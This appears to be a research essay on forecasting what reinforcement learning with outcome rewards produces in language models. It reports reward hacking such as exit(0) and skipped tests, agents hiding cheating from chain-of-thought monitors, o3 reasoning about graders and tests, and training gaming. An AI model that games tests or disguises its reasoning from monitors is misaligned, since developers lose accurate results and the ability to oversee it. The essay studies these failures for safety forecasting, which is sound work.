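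The reader argued only from incentives, without mentioning the negotiating and translating agents whose English had drifted when they were rewarded only for success. People don't seem to have thought much about those experiments in January 2025 either. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that o1's training data contained a lot of Chinese, and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected that the cause was Chinese data-labelling services. Neither explanation, as Fudzilla reported it, involved the reward.

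Lanham's most specific warning was about a different behaviour. If developers fine-tuned a model on people's approval of its reasoning, it might learn to disguise that reasoning or hide messages in it. Baker and colleagues tried something similar in 2025, when they made a monitor's verdict on a coding agent's trace part of its reward. At first this produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. With further training, the agent kept cheating but wrote traces that looked harmless. More than two years earlier, Lanham had described the kind of behaviour, the form it could take and the condition that could produce it, while no one predicted language mixing in as much detail.

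### Does a hoped-for result count as a prediction?

OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, states that the model learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI was reporting a result, but anyone who read it in September 2024 could have guessed that the next company's reasoning model would re-check its work too. OpenAI published little about the training, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had first learned self-correction from examples. R1-Zero seemed to settle that question four months later, but later work that traced "wait" through pretraining and mid-training reopened it.

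In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled that the team had wanted a model that could backtrack, recognise its mistakes and try different approaches, and had discussed at length how to build one. As a baseline, they just let the model think for longer, and these abilities appeared "almost emergently".

Lightman had waited a long time to see a language model backtrack, but had come to feel he never would, because language models only predict the next token. He changed his mind when a newly trained model beat all the team's specially built systems at mathematics and its traces showed it identifying when it was stuck and backtracking.

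The team had therefore described the form of the behaviour quite precisely, but as something they wanted. Lightman didn't think it would probably happen, so he hadn't predicted it. Brown did predict the kind of behaviour, since he was confident that longer thinking would improve results. But he and his colleagues were still wondering how to enable backtracking when the simplest method they tried produced it, so they hadn't predicted the conditions. They also gave these accounts after o1 had succeeded, and may have overstated their early confidence or doubt, since both make good anecdotes.

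*DeepSeek-R1* states the hypothesis that unrestricted reinforcement learning can bring out new reasoning capabilities better than human reasoning patterns can. The hypothesis appears in the same paper as the result, so the paper alone can't establish that it came first. The design of the run is better evidence, because DeepSeek's team had to decide before training began to skip fine-tuning and to leave advice about reasoning out of the prompt.

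That shows that the team thought the idea was worth trying, but they may not have expected it to work. If success would be worth 20 times what a run costs, the run is a good bet even with a 10% chance of success. "New reasoning capabilities" is also broad enough to cover almost any improvement. The researchers' delight at the aha moment suggests that they hadn't expected the improvement to take this form.

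Unlike the forecasts about language, Brown's confidence came directly from game-playing agents. He had worked on poker programs, and he pointed out that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move instantly. However, AlphaGo did its extra thinking with a search procedure that its designers had built in, and Brown said that the same procedure doesn't work for poker. The games gave him good reason to expect that more thinking would help a language model, but much less reason to expect that the model would develop its own way of thinking for longer.

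DeepSeek's introduction argues from the limits of human examples and doesn't mention games. In July 2025, after R1-Zero's results were known, Li and colleagues compared outcome-reward training to the step from AlphaGo, which began by learning from human play, to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch.

### Years of warnings about rewards

The record for test special-casing is much longer. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made reward hacking one of the five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their examples was an imaginary cleaning robot that disables its vision because it earns reward for seeing no mess. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. OpenAI's boat example followed later that year. Later work included Krakovna's list, DeepMind's warning that even a final outcome can be hard to specify,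 and experiments by Pan and colleagues in which larger networks did worse on the intended goal.

Together these amount to a clear prediction, up to nine years in advance, of the kind of behaviour that would appear. The prediction could have been wrong, because language models might have learned so much from honest human programmers that they never exploited a weak test. OpenAI's 2016 suggestion that human demonstrations would help gave some reason to expect this.

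The form was also partly foreseeable. Someone who read in 2018 about how GenProg passed its tests could have predicted that a language model in its place would skip tests, tamper with them or satisfy them without solving the problem. Some details would still have been surprising, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelling its special cases in the comments.

Predicting the conditions is much harder, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer prepares 1,000 coding environments, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a gap that nobody noticed. The chance that at least one of them contains a gap is:

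1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

It is then fairly safe to forecast that a model will find a gap to exploit in some environment, if it searches hard enough. But a forecast that a particular environment has a gap will be right only 1% of the time. Forecasts of reward hacking have a good record partly because they usually don't specify the environment.

The warnings did include a rough prediction that the problem would get worse as agents became more capable. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work for this and add what they call anecdotal evidence that their own agents found more complex and harder-to-detect exploits as they scaled up reinforcement learning. The rates that Anthropic measured fell during 2025, so a forecast that more capable models would cheat more often would have been less accurate than a forecast that their cheating would become more sophisticated.

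Experience with simulated agents and evolved programs informed forecasts of this behaviour more clearly than forecasts of the other three, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still relied heavily on imagined cases.

### Longer answers, but not doubtful ones

By 2024, researchers knew that training on preferences tends to make answers longer, because people and models that judge answers often favour the longer one. DeepSeek accounted for this when it trained a reward model for R1's helpfulness, by making sure that the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the whole dataset.

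That knowledge applies poorly to outcome rewards, because a program that checks a number doesn't reward length. The pressures that researchers later found in outcome-reward training, such as GRPO's division by length and the spread of useful hesitation from hard problems to easy ones, don't depend on anyone's preferences. Long answers also don't necessarily express doubt. There is no known dated forecast of doubt-filled reasoning.

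Brown came close to describing the problem in the interview about o1. He said more time helps with a Sudoku, because a correct solution is easy to recognise, but someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think for two years without getting any closer to naming it. He didn't suggest that a model might reason at length about such questions anyway, and o1 was already public by then.

Someone could have predicted part of the behaviour from published material, but a behaviour can follow from known facts without anyone having worked it out. DeepSeek published GRPO's formula, including the division by answer length, in 2024, but Liu and colleagues didn't explain the division's side effect until 2025. The rule that let hide-and-seek agents move while standing on a box was just as open to inspection.

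### What developers did beforehand

Precautions are often better evidence of what people expected than their remarks are, because precautions cost something and have to come before the trouble.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in R1-Zero because it had seen models hack them, and because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the process. R1 also had to handle general questions that no program can mark, so the team used reward models for those but limited their influence. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to reduce interference with the reasoning. To build that reward model's training data, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers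 four times, with their order assigned at random, in case DeepSeek-V3 favoured whichever answer came first.

DeepSeek had learned from its own work on language models to expect them to exploit learned judges. It took no comparable precautions against language mixing or excessive length in R1-Zero, and added a language reward only in R1, after mixing had appeared. This doesn't prove that mixing surprised the team, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would do without interference and might have left the reward out even if it had expected some Chinese.

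Avoiding learned judges still left room for reward hacking. DeepSeek's reward for code depended on a fixed set of tests, and a model can exploit gaps in those tests just as it can exploit a learned judge's errors.

OpenAI had foreseen the most obvious exploit of this sort, and its standard set-up didn't allow agents to change the test files or the testing framework. But the agent in Baker and colleagues' study found many other shortcuts, and the researchers say this variety shows how hard it is to anticipate every exploit.

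Their other precaution was to monitor the run in progress. On the two shortcuts that spread through almost every environment, a monitor given the agent's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of cases, while one given only the actions and outputs caught 60%. The monitor flagged the `exit(0)` shortcut at the same time as the researchers noticed it, and flagged the `SkipTest` shortcut before they did.

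To block an exploit in advance, a developer has to know its form, but monitoring for one requires only a general idea of the kind of behaviour to expect. The monitor's instructions were only to look for signs that the agent was hacking or skipping tests without implementing the feature properly. The old warnings were therefore useful for monitoring, even though developers couldn't have learned from them to look for `exit(0)`.

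The same researchers made better predictions in their later experiments. They deliberately built environments with an easy exploit and correctly expected the agent to learn it. They predicted the kind of behaviour, its form and the conditions that would produce it, but only after watching similar agents cheat.

### From hide-and-seek to coding tests

Bowen Baker was the first author of both the hide-and-seek study in 2019 and OpenAI's reward hacking study in 2025, which makes him the most obvious person to have carried a lesson from one field to the other. In both studies, researchers wrote the rules of an environment, and agents found behaviours that the researchers hadn't realised those rules allowed.

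However, the opening sections of the 2025 paper don't discuss hide-and-seek. They mention control tasks only in a clause that also lists language modelling and recommendation systems as areas where reward hacking has occurred. They give more space to Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails and people began farming rats.

Papers are a poor record of what their authors have learned, so this is weak evidence of Baker's own thinking. The team worked as if it expected surprises, since it locked the tests, monitored the run and patched the gaps as they appeared. They could have learned to do this from experience with simulated agents or from a few months of ordinary work on coding models.

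### Hindsight, vagueness and forgotten forecasts

When OpenAI published its coding results, one reader on an AI safety forum remarked that many people had predicted "this sort of thing", but didn't name any of them. The remark is fair if it means that people predicted the general kind of behaviour. But the phrase is vague enough to cover almost any exploit, and it is easier to make it fit once the exploit is known.

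Self-verification has gone through the same change. Lightman hadn't expected it, but in the December 2025 review that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that models "spontaneously develop" strategies that look like reasoning, which makes self-verification sound expected.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) also presents a theory that came after the behaviour it predicts. It models an agent that can take "thought actions", which change only its own thoughts. Ordinary reinforcement learning should lead such an agent to think if thinking raises its expected reward. The paper argues that prompting a language model to reason does raise the model's expected reward, so the paper's theorem predicts that reinforcement learning will produce thinking, "which is in fact what recent work has found".

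The theory predicts this result only in the logical sense, because the result came first. But a developer could use it to forecast the next run by first making the starting model reason and measuring whether its score improves. The theory also fits the audio model whose reasoning shrank to almost nothing while its accuracy rose, if short replies were right as often as long ones.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for the forecasts about language, because the same starting point supports opposite conclusions. Lanham's reader argued that rewarding correct conclusions would make reasoning drift from human language. Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that because models learn from human text, the most useful reasoning will probably be in human language too, and training will reinforce it. Both arguments are plausible, and both sides can claim success because the traces were mostly readable, with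 some foreign words and odd vocabulary. A forecast of how many tokens would be in another language after a given amount of training would have shown which side was right.

The evidence from later models is inconclusive. Andresen writes in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that o3 drifted furthest and that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became steadily more legible, and takes the improvement as a sign of deliberate correction. According to a more cautious assessment in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, two GPT-5.2 traces contained none of o3's strange words but still resembled its reasoning. If OpenAI did intervene, the improvement is weak evidence about what outcome rewards do on their own.

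People still repeat Karpathy's remark because something like it happened, and they would probably have forgotten it otherwise. The discussion of Lanham's proposal is valuable because it preserves less successful forecasts alongside the good one. Another participant expected AI systems to move towards end-to-end training with intermediate steps that people can't interpret, and thought that such systems would win in the long run. Outcome rewards did bring something like end-to-end training, but the reasoning models that followed wrote their steps in words. Lightman's doubt about backtracking also proved wrong, and it is public only because he mentioned it in an interview.

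This selection matters most for language mixing, where the only evidence of a prediction is one remark and one forum comment, either of which could have been a lucky guess. It matters much less for special-casing, since the warnings were numerous, prominent and consistent for years. For verbose hedging, the risk is instead that somebody made a good forecast and no one noticed it.

| Behaviour | Best forecast | Grade | Source of the reasoning |
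|---|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | A reader's reply to Lanham's 2022 proposal | Kind and main condition; the form fits o3's vocabulary better than language mixing | Incentives in training |
| Self-verification | OpenAI researchers' wish for backtracking, which they described after o1's release | Kind; form only as a hope; not conditions | AlphaGo and poker programs |
| Test special-casing | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and later warnings | Kind; form in part; conditions only roughly | Imagined robots, game-playing agents and evolved programs |
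| Verbose hedging | None found | None, though longer answers were familiar | Preference training, for length only |

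## Can a developer now predict what a training run will produce?

A developer can predict some of what a training run will produce. By late 2026, researchers could forecast which of several known exploits a small model would learn first, and roughly when an exploit would become dominant in a run. They had begun to record such forecasts before training. No comparable forecast for a large commercial run seems to be public. The methods also work much better for exploits that someone has already thought of.

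The forecasts are based on what the starting model already does, what the reward accepts, and what smaller models did in a similar environment.

### What the starting model already does

If reinforcement learning amplifies what already appears in successful answers, a developer can try to predict the result by sampling the starting model many times and reading the answers that would earn a reward. The simplest such prediction is of accuracy alone. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the better a base model did when allowed several attempts at each problem, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning.

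Whether training will produce a particular behaviour depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is beforehand. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The team also changed the starting rate directly through fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned towards the quotation learned it quickly, while those fine-tuned away from it failed to learn it.

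These figures don't give a general threshold, because the number of attempts matters too. A behaviour can be missing from the sample and still turn up in training. If 4,000 sampled answers contain no example, the true rate could be as high as about 0.075% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would contain about 4,000 examples.

Researchers rarely know exactly what a base model learned in pretraining, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own models from scratch in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. The models had only 100 million parameters and learned from synthetic arithmetic problems, which the team could present as stories about places such as a zoo or a school.

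In one experiment, the pretraining data covered problems of every length in one setting, but only the simplest two-step problems in a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models could carry their skills over to the second setting, even on problems with 20 operations, when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. So a developer who wants to know whether a skill will spread to a new setting should check the starting model for the skill's simplest parts as well as the finished skill.

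The amplification rule fails in another of their experiments. Pretraining included only problems with up to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the models could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 range improved their results on both ranges. Anyone who had sampled the base model on the hardest problems would have found almost no successes to amplify and wrongly predicted no improvement.

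A forecast can also be wrong in the other direction. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could carry out every step of a task reliably and still not improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of examples that combined the steps was enough to start learning. Clay and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach behaviours that were almost absent at the start if the reward gave partial credit for getting closer to the target. The four behaviours came from training with outcome rewards, which don't give partial credit, so the amplification rule should be most reliable for that kind of training.

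The sample has to come from the model just before reinforcement learning. OLMo-3 hardly ever wrote "wait" until mid-training, so an earlier sample would have been misleading. With the right sample, a developer can see what form a behaviour takes, and can sometimes predict that a behaviour missing from it won't appear after training. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs on base models that lacked "wait", and the word stayed rare in 17 of them. But sampling alone doesn't show which of the observed habits the reward will reinforce.

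### What the reward accepts

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles for testing simulated agents. In some of them, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In one of these, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect reward by going back and forth over a single arrow. This is nearly the same flaw as in CoastRunners, where OpenAI's boat circled in a lagoon.

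Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested language models on them without any further training. These are the average results in Boat Race, with 50 moves per attempt:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
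| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Çağatan and Zhao's example, GPT-5-mini kept looping between two cells even after writing that it had been oscillating, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's loop reward hacking, but it looks more like the model got stuck. GPT-5-mini earned less than half as much observed reward as the model that completed laps, and its prompt didn't describe the reward.

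The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao couldn't retrain GPT-5-mini, so they used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four learned to go back and forth over one arrow. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average observed reward from about −24 to about 22, and its average hidden score from about −23 to about 0. Both improved, but the gap between them grew from about 1 point to about 22.

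Laps earned only slightly more observed reward than going back and forth (about 24 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps, compared with about 22). When two strategies earn almost the same reward, training will probably reinforce the one that the model finds first, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the models in training never tried a full lap. In another gridworld with a shortcut, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the model's use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

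The lesson from simulated agents carried over well in one respect. The flaw in Boat Race is in the reward, so someone who understood the puzzle in 2017 could have predicted the kind of failure and its form in a language model nine years later. They couldn't have predicted that one untrained model would loop while another completed laps.

Some other failures came from models misreading the grid. In a puzzle about reaching a goal on an island, the smaller Qwen models learned to walk into the water. They had apparently misidentified it as the goal, since both end the attempt and drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect. A developer who inspected only the reward wouldn't have expected either mistake.

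Inspection finds many gaps in real tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models keep hacking their rewards, cites two audits of carefully made benchmarks. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited tested for features missing from the task description. A model trained on tasks like these could sometimes earn the reward only by working out what the grader would accept.

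The essay also points to an easily overlooked gap in many training environments, which may have no user, simulated or real. In ordinary use, a model that has run out of honest ideas for a coding task could tell the user that it is stuck. Without a user, stopping to admit failure earns no reward. Only actions that continue the task can earn one, so over many such tasks the model may learn never to stop.

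Adding a few tasks that reward giving up might not be enough. If the model can discover within a minute that those tasks are impossible, for example because a file is missing, it may learn to report failure early but never after hours of work.

The first step of this argument follows directly from the reward. The further claim that the habit will spread to ordinary use is a guess, and the essay's author admits having no direct evidence about how developers simulate users. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could hand a faulty task to a human, so at least that model hadn't learned to always keep going. The argument predicts dogged persistence and roughly when to expect it, but not whether it will take the form of special-casing, longer reasoning or honest hard work.

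### Which exploit comes first

The two methods become much more precise in combination. When no simple rule can check an answer, developers sometimes have another language model compare it with a reference answer. Such graders have odd weaknesses, and some will accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predicted which weakness a model would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

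exposure = attempts per step × share that use the exploit × share of those that the grader accepts

Their runs had 256 attempts per step. If an exploit appears in 4% of attempts and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1 rewarded exploits per step. An exploit that appears in 1% of attempts and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. Training should favour the first exploit, even though the grader accepts the second at a higher rate.

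An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted the right exploit in 6 of the 12, and the model's starting habits alone predicted it in 2. The team then recorded forecasts for ten more runs before training, and nine were right.

This is about as close as anyone has come to predicting form and conditions together, but the circumstances were favourable. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had a list of 14 exploits to look for. These exploits were so rare in the original model (19 in 174,760 answers) that the researchers had to plant them through fine-tuning. In three runs without planting, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit to take hold, and in several runs a different one later replaced it.

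Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where GRPO gives each rewarded attempt a larger advantage. So even with a complete list of exploits, a developer can't forecast the result of a training run without also knowing how hard the tasks are.

### What smaller models did in flawed environments

A third approach is to put flaws in training tasks on purpose and see whether models exploit them. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* (2025) used five "vulnerability games", each with an exploitable flaw in a measure of success, a tool or the model's evaluation of itself. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently learned the exploits, which raised their reward but reduced correctness or safety. The exploits carried over to new tasks, and other models could learn them from training data that an exploiting model had produced.

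*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar transfer in programming. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a flawed version of the Countdown number game, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked 41% of the time on a separate coding benchmark, compared with 4% at the start. Qwen3-8B rose only to 17% under the same training.

These results support a qualitative forecast that if an environment has a flaw a model can find, training will probably strengthen the exploit, and the exploit may spread. They don't show how often ordinary environments have such flaws, because the researchers planted the flaws in these environments. The difference between the two Qwen models also shows that extrapolating from one model to another is uncertain.

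In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) extrapolated more carefully. They trained models on programming problems with a known loophole and tried to predict the training step at which at least half of all attempts would be hacks. In the main environment, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution but didn't supply the function, so a model could write its own version that passed any solution.

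Deng and colleagues built a simple simulator using data from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For each problem, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure, and estimates how a reward on one problem changes the chances on the others. They used it to forecast the results of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Before forecasting, they allowed themselves to sample the larger model but not to train it.

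The simulator's predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary a lot. One of the eight set-ups had zero error by both methods, probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts in any run. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is about 13%, which is still good.

The model's initial hacking rate alone was a poor predictor of how soon hacking would become dominant, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Hacking became dominant sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem. It also did so when the easy problems came first, perhaps because this left the hard ones, with few honest successes, for the end.

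In a second environment, which is closer to test special-casing, a program could earn full reward by passing the few examples shown in the prompt. Among programs that passed only those examples, genuine but flawed attempts to solve the problem were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A developer who counted rewarded attempts at the start would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Hard-coding probably became dominant because it transfers easily between problems.

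So small models can help to predict when a known form of hacking will take over, which sampling and inspection don't reveal well. But Deng and colleagues made their forecasts within one model family and one pool of problems, and the larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in simulated agents, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts across larger differences in size.

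*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) previews what a new reward would produce without a new training run, by combining the outputs of models already trained on other rewards. For rewards that mixed correctness with answer length, the preview came close to a model actually trained on the reward in both respects. But both were rewarded directly, and the experiments don't test whether a preview would reveal an unplanned side effect.

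### When o3 began to think about its graders

A behaviour is harder to forecast if it appears on tasks that were never part of training. OpenAI and Apollo Research found an example in their March 2026 work tracing o3's use of "watchers". The training included no alignment tests, but over the part of capabilities training they studied, the share of o3's traces on alignment tests that mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, o3 made no remarks of this kind.

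o3 wasn't just writing more. In a test about falsifying records, its reasoning about oversight increased while its traces stayed about the same length. It also didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards, so the change seems to have been in how readily it raised the subject.

The incentives in a test mattered too. In one test, the developers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. o3 mentioned evaluation more often as training progressed, but this increase did not occur when they said that a low score would block deployment.

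Theorists had expected something like this. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about "training gaming", in which a model understands how its training works and acts to score well in it. This predicted the general kind of behaviour well, but o3's behaviour was messier than the theory might suggest. The model used words for training and evaluation almost interchangeably, speculated about hidden tests that might not exist, and sometimes wrote that it wanted to maximise "final reward" without making clear whether it wanted the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Carlsmith did not predict which model would start doing this, or at what point in its training.

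None of the three methods would have made the forecast easy. A developer who sampled o3 on coding tasks would have seen no mention of alignment tests, either early in training or at the end. Sampling on alignment tests would have turned up the 2%, but the training included no such tests, so there was no obvious reason under the amplification rule to expect that figure to grow. Searching the environments for exploits wouldn't have helped much, since successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout. A small model might not have reasoned about its graders at all.

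Metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading and oversight of any kind, is a broader category and gave a better clue. It increased on capability tests as well as alignment tests, which makes sense if working out what a hidden test will check helps a model pass it. A developer who had measured metagaming on coding tasks could have guessed that it would spread to other situations that look like tests. OpenAI reports the same increase in more recent runs, so a developer can now predict it in the next run simply because it happened before.

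### A forecast that could fail

Suppose a developer plans to train a base model on 1,000 programming puzzles for 400 steps. In each step, the model will attempt 32 puzzles 16 times each, for a total of 512 attempts. The reward depends only on tests that the model can read. A second set of tests stays hidden from the model.

Before training, the developer samples 16 attempts at each puzzle and checks which shortcuts the reward would accept:

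| Shortcut | Share of attempts | Accepted | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded outputs | 1.5% | 80% | 6.1 |
| Function that returns a constant | 4% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Edited test files | 2% | 0%, because the files are locked | 0 |

The developer also trains a much smaller model ten times on the same puzzles and fits a simulator to the results. In 80% of the simulated runs, shortcuts make up half of all attempts for the first time between steps 150 and 280. The base model almost never writes "wait". All these numbers are invented, but a real developer could measure each of them. The developer then dates and files this forecast:

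| Grade | Forecast | Chance | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | By step 400, over 10% of attempts pass the visible tests but none of the hidden ones | 90% | The share never exceeds 10% |
| Form | Hard-coded outputs are the first shortcut to gain five percentage points | 75% | Another shortcut gets there first, or none does |
| Conditions | Shortcuts first make up half of attempts between steps 150 and 280 | 60% | It happens earlier, later or never |
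| Conditions | In a second run that also rewards passing the hidden tests, hard-coding never gains five points | 80% | It gains five points |
| Form | "Wait" stays below one use per 20,000 tokens | 90% | It becomes more common than that |

The chances are reasoned judgements. The timing forecast gets 60%, less than the simulator's 80%, because the small model may be a poor guide to the large one. The forecast for the second run assumes that the hidden tests reject 95% of the hard-coded programs that pass the visible ones, which would cut exposure from 6.1 to about 0.3. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no exploit with exposure below 1.92 took hold. The 75% for hard-coding allows for a shortcut that isn't on the list. If the model finds something like the `exit(0)` bug that OpenAI's agent found, the forecast of the exploit's form is wrong, even if such a bug seems predictable in hindsight.

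The second run is the most useful for learning about causes. If hard-coding spreads in both runs, the gap in the visible tests wasn't the explanation, even if the first forecast looked accurate.

One training run can't show whether a developer was right to give a predicted result an 80% chance, since forecasts made at 80% should fail one time in five. But if a developer made ten independent forecasts at 80% and only four came true, the forecasts were almost certainly overconfident, because four or fewer would come true less than 1% of the time if 80% were right.
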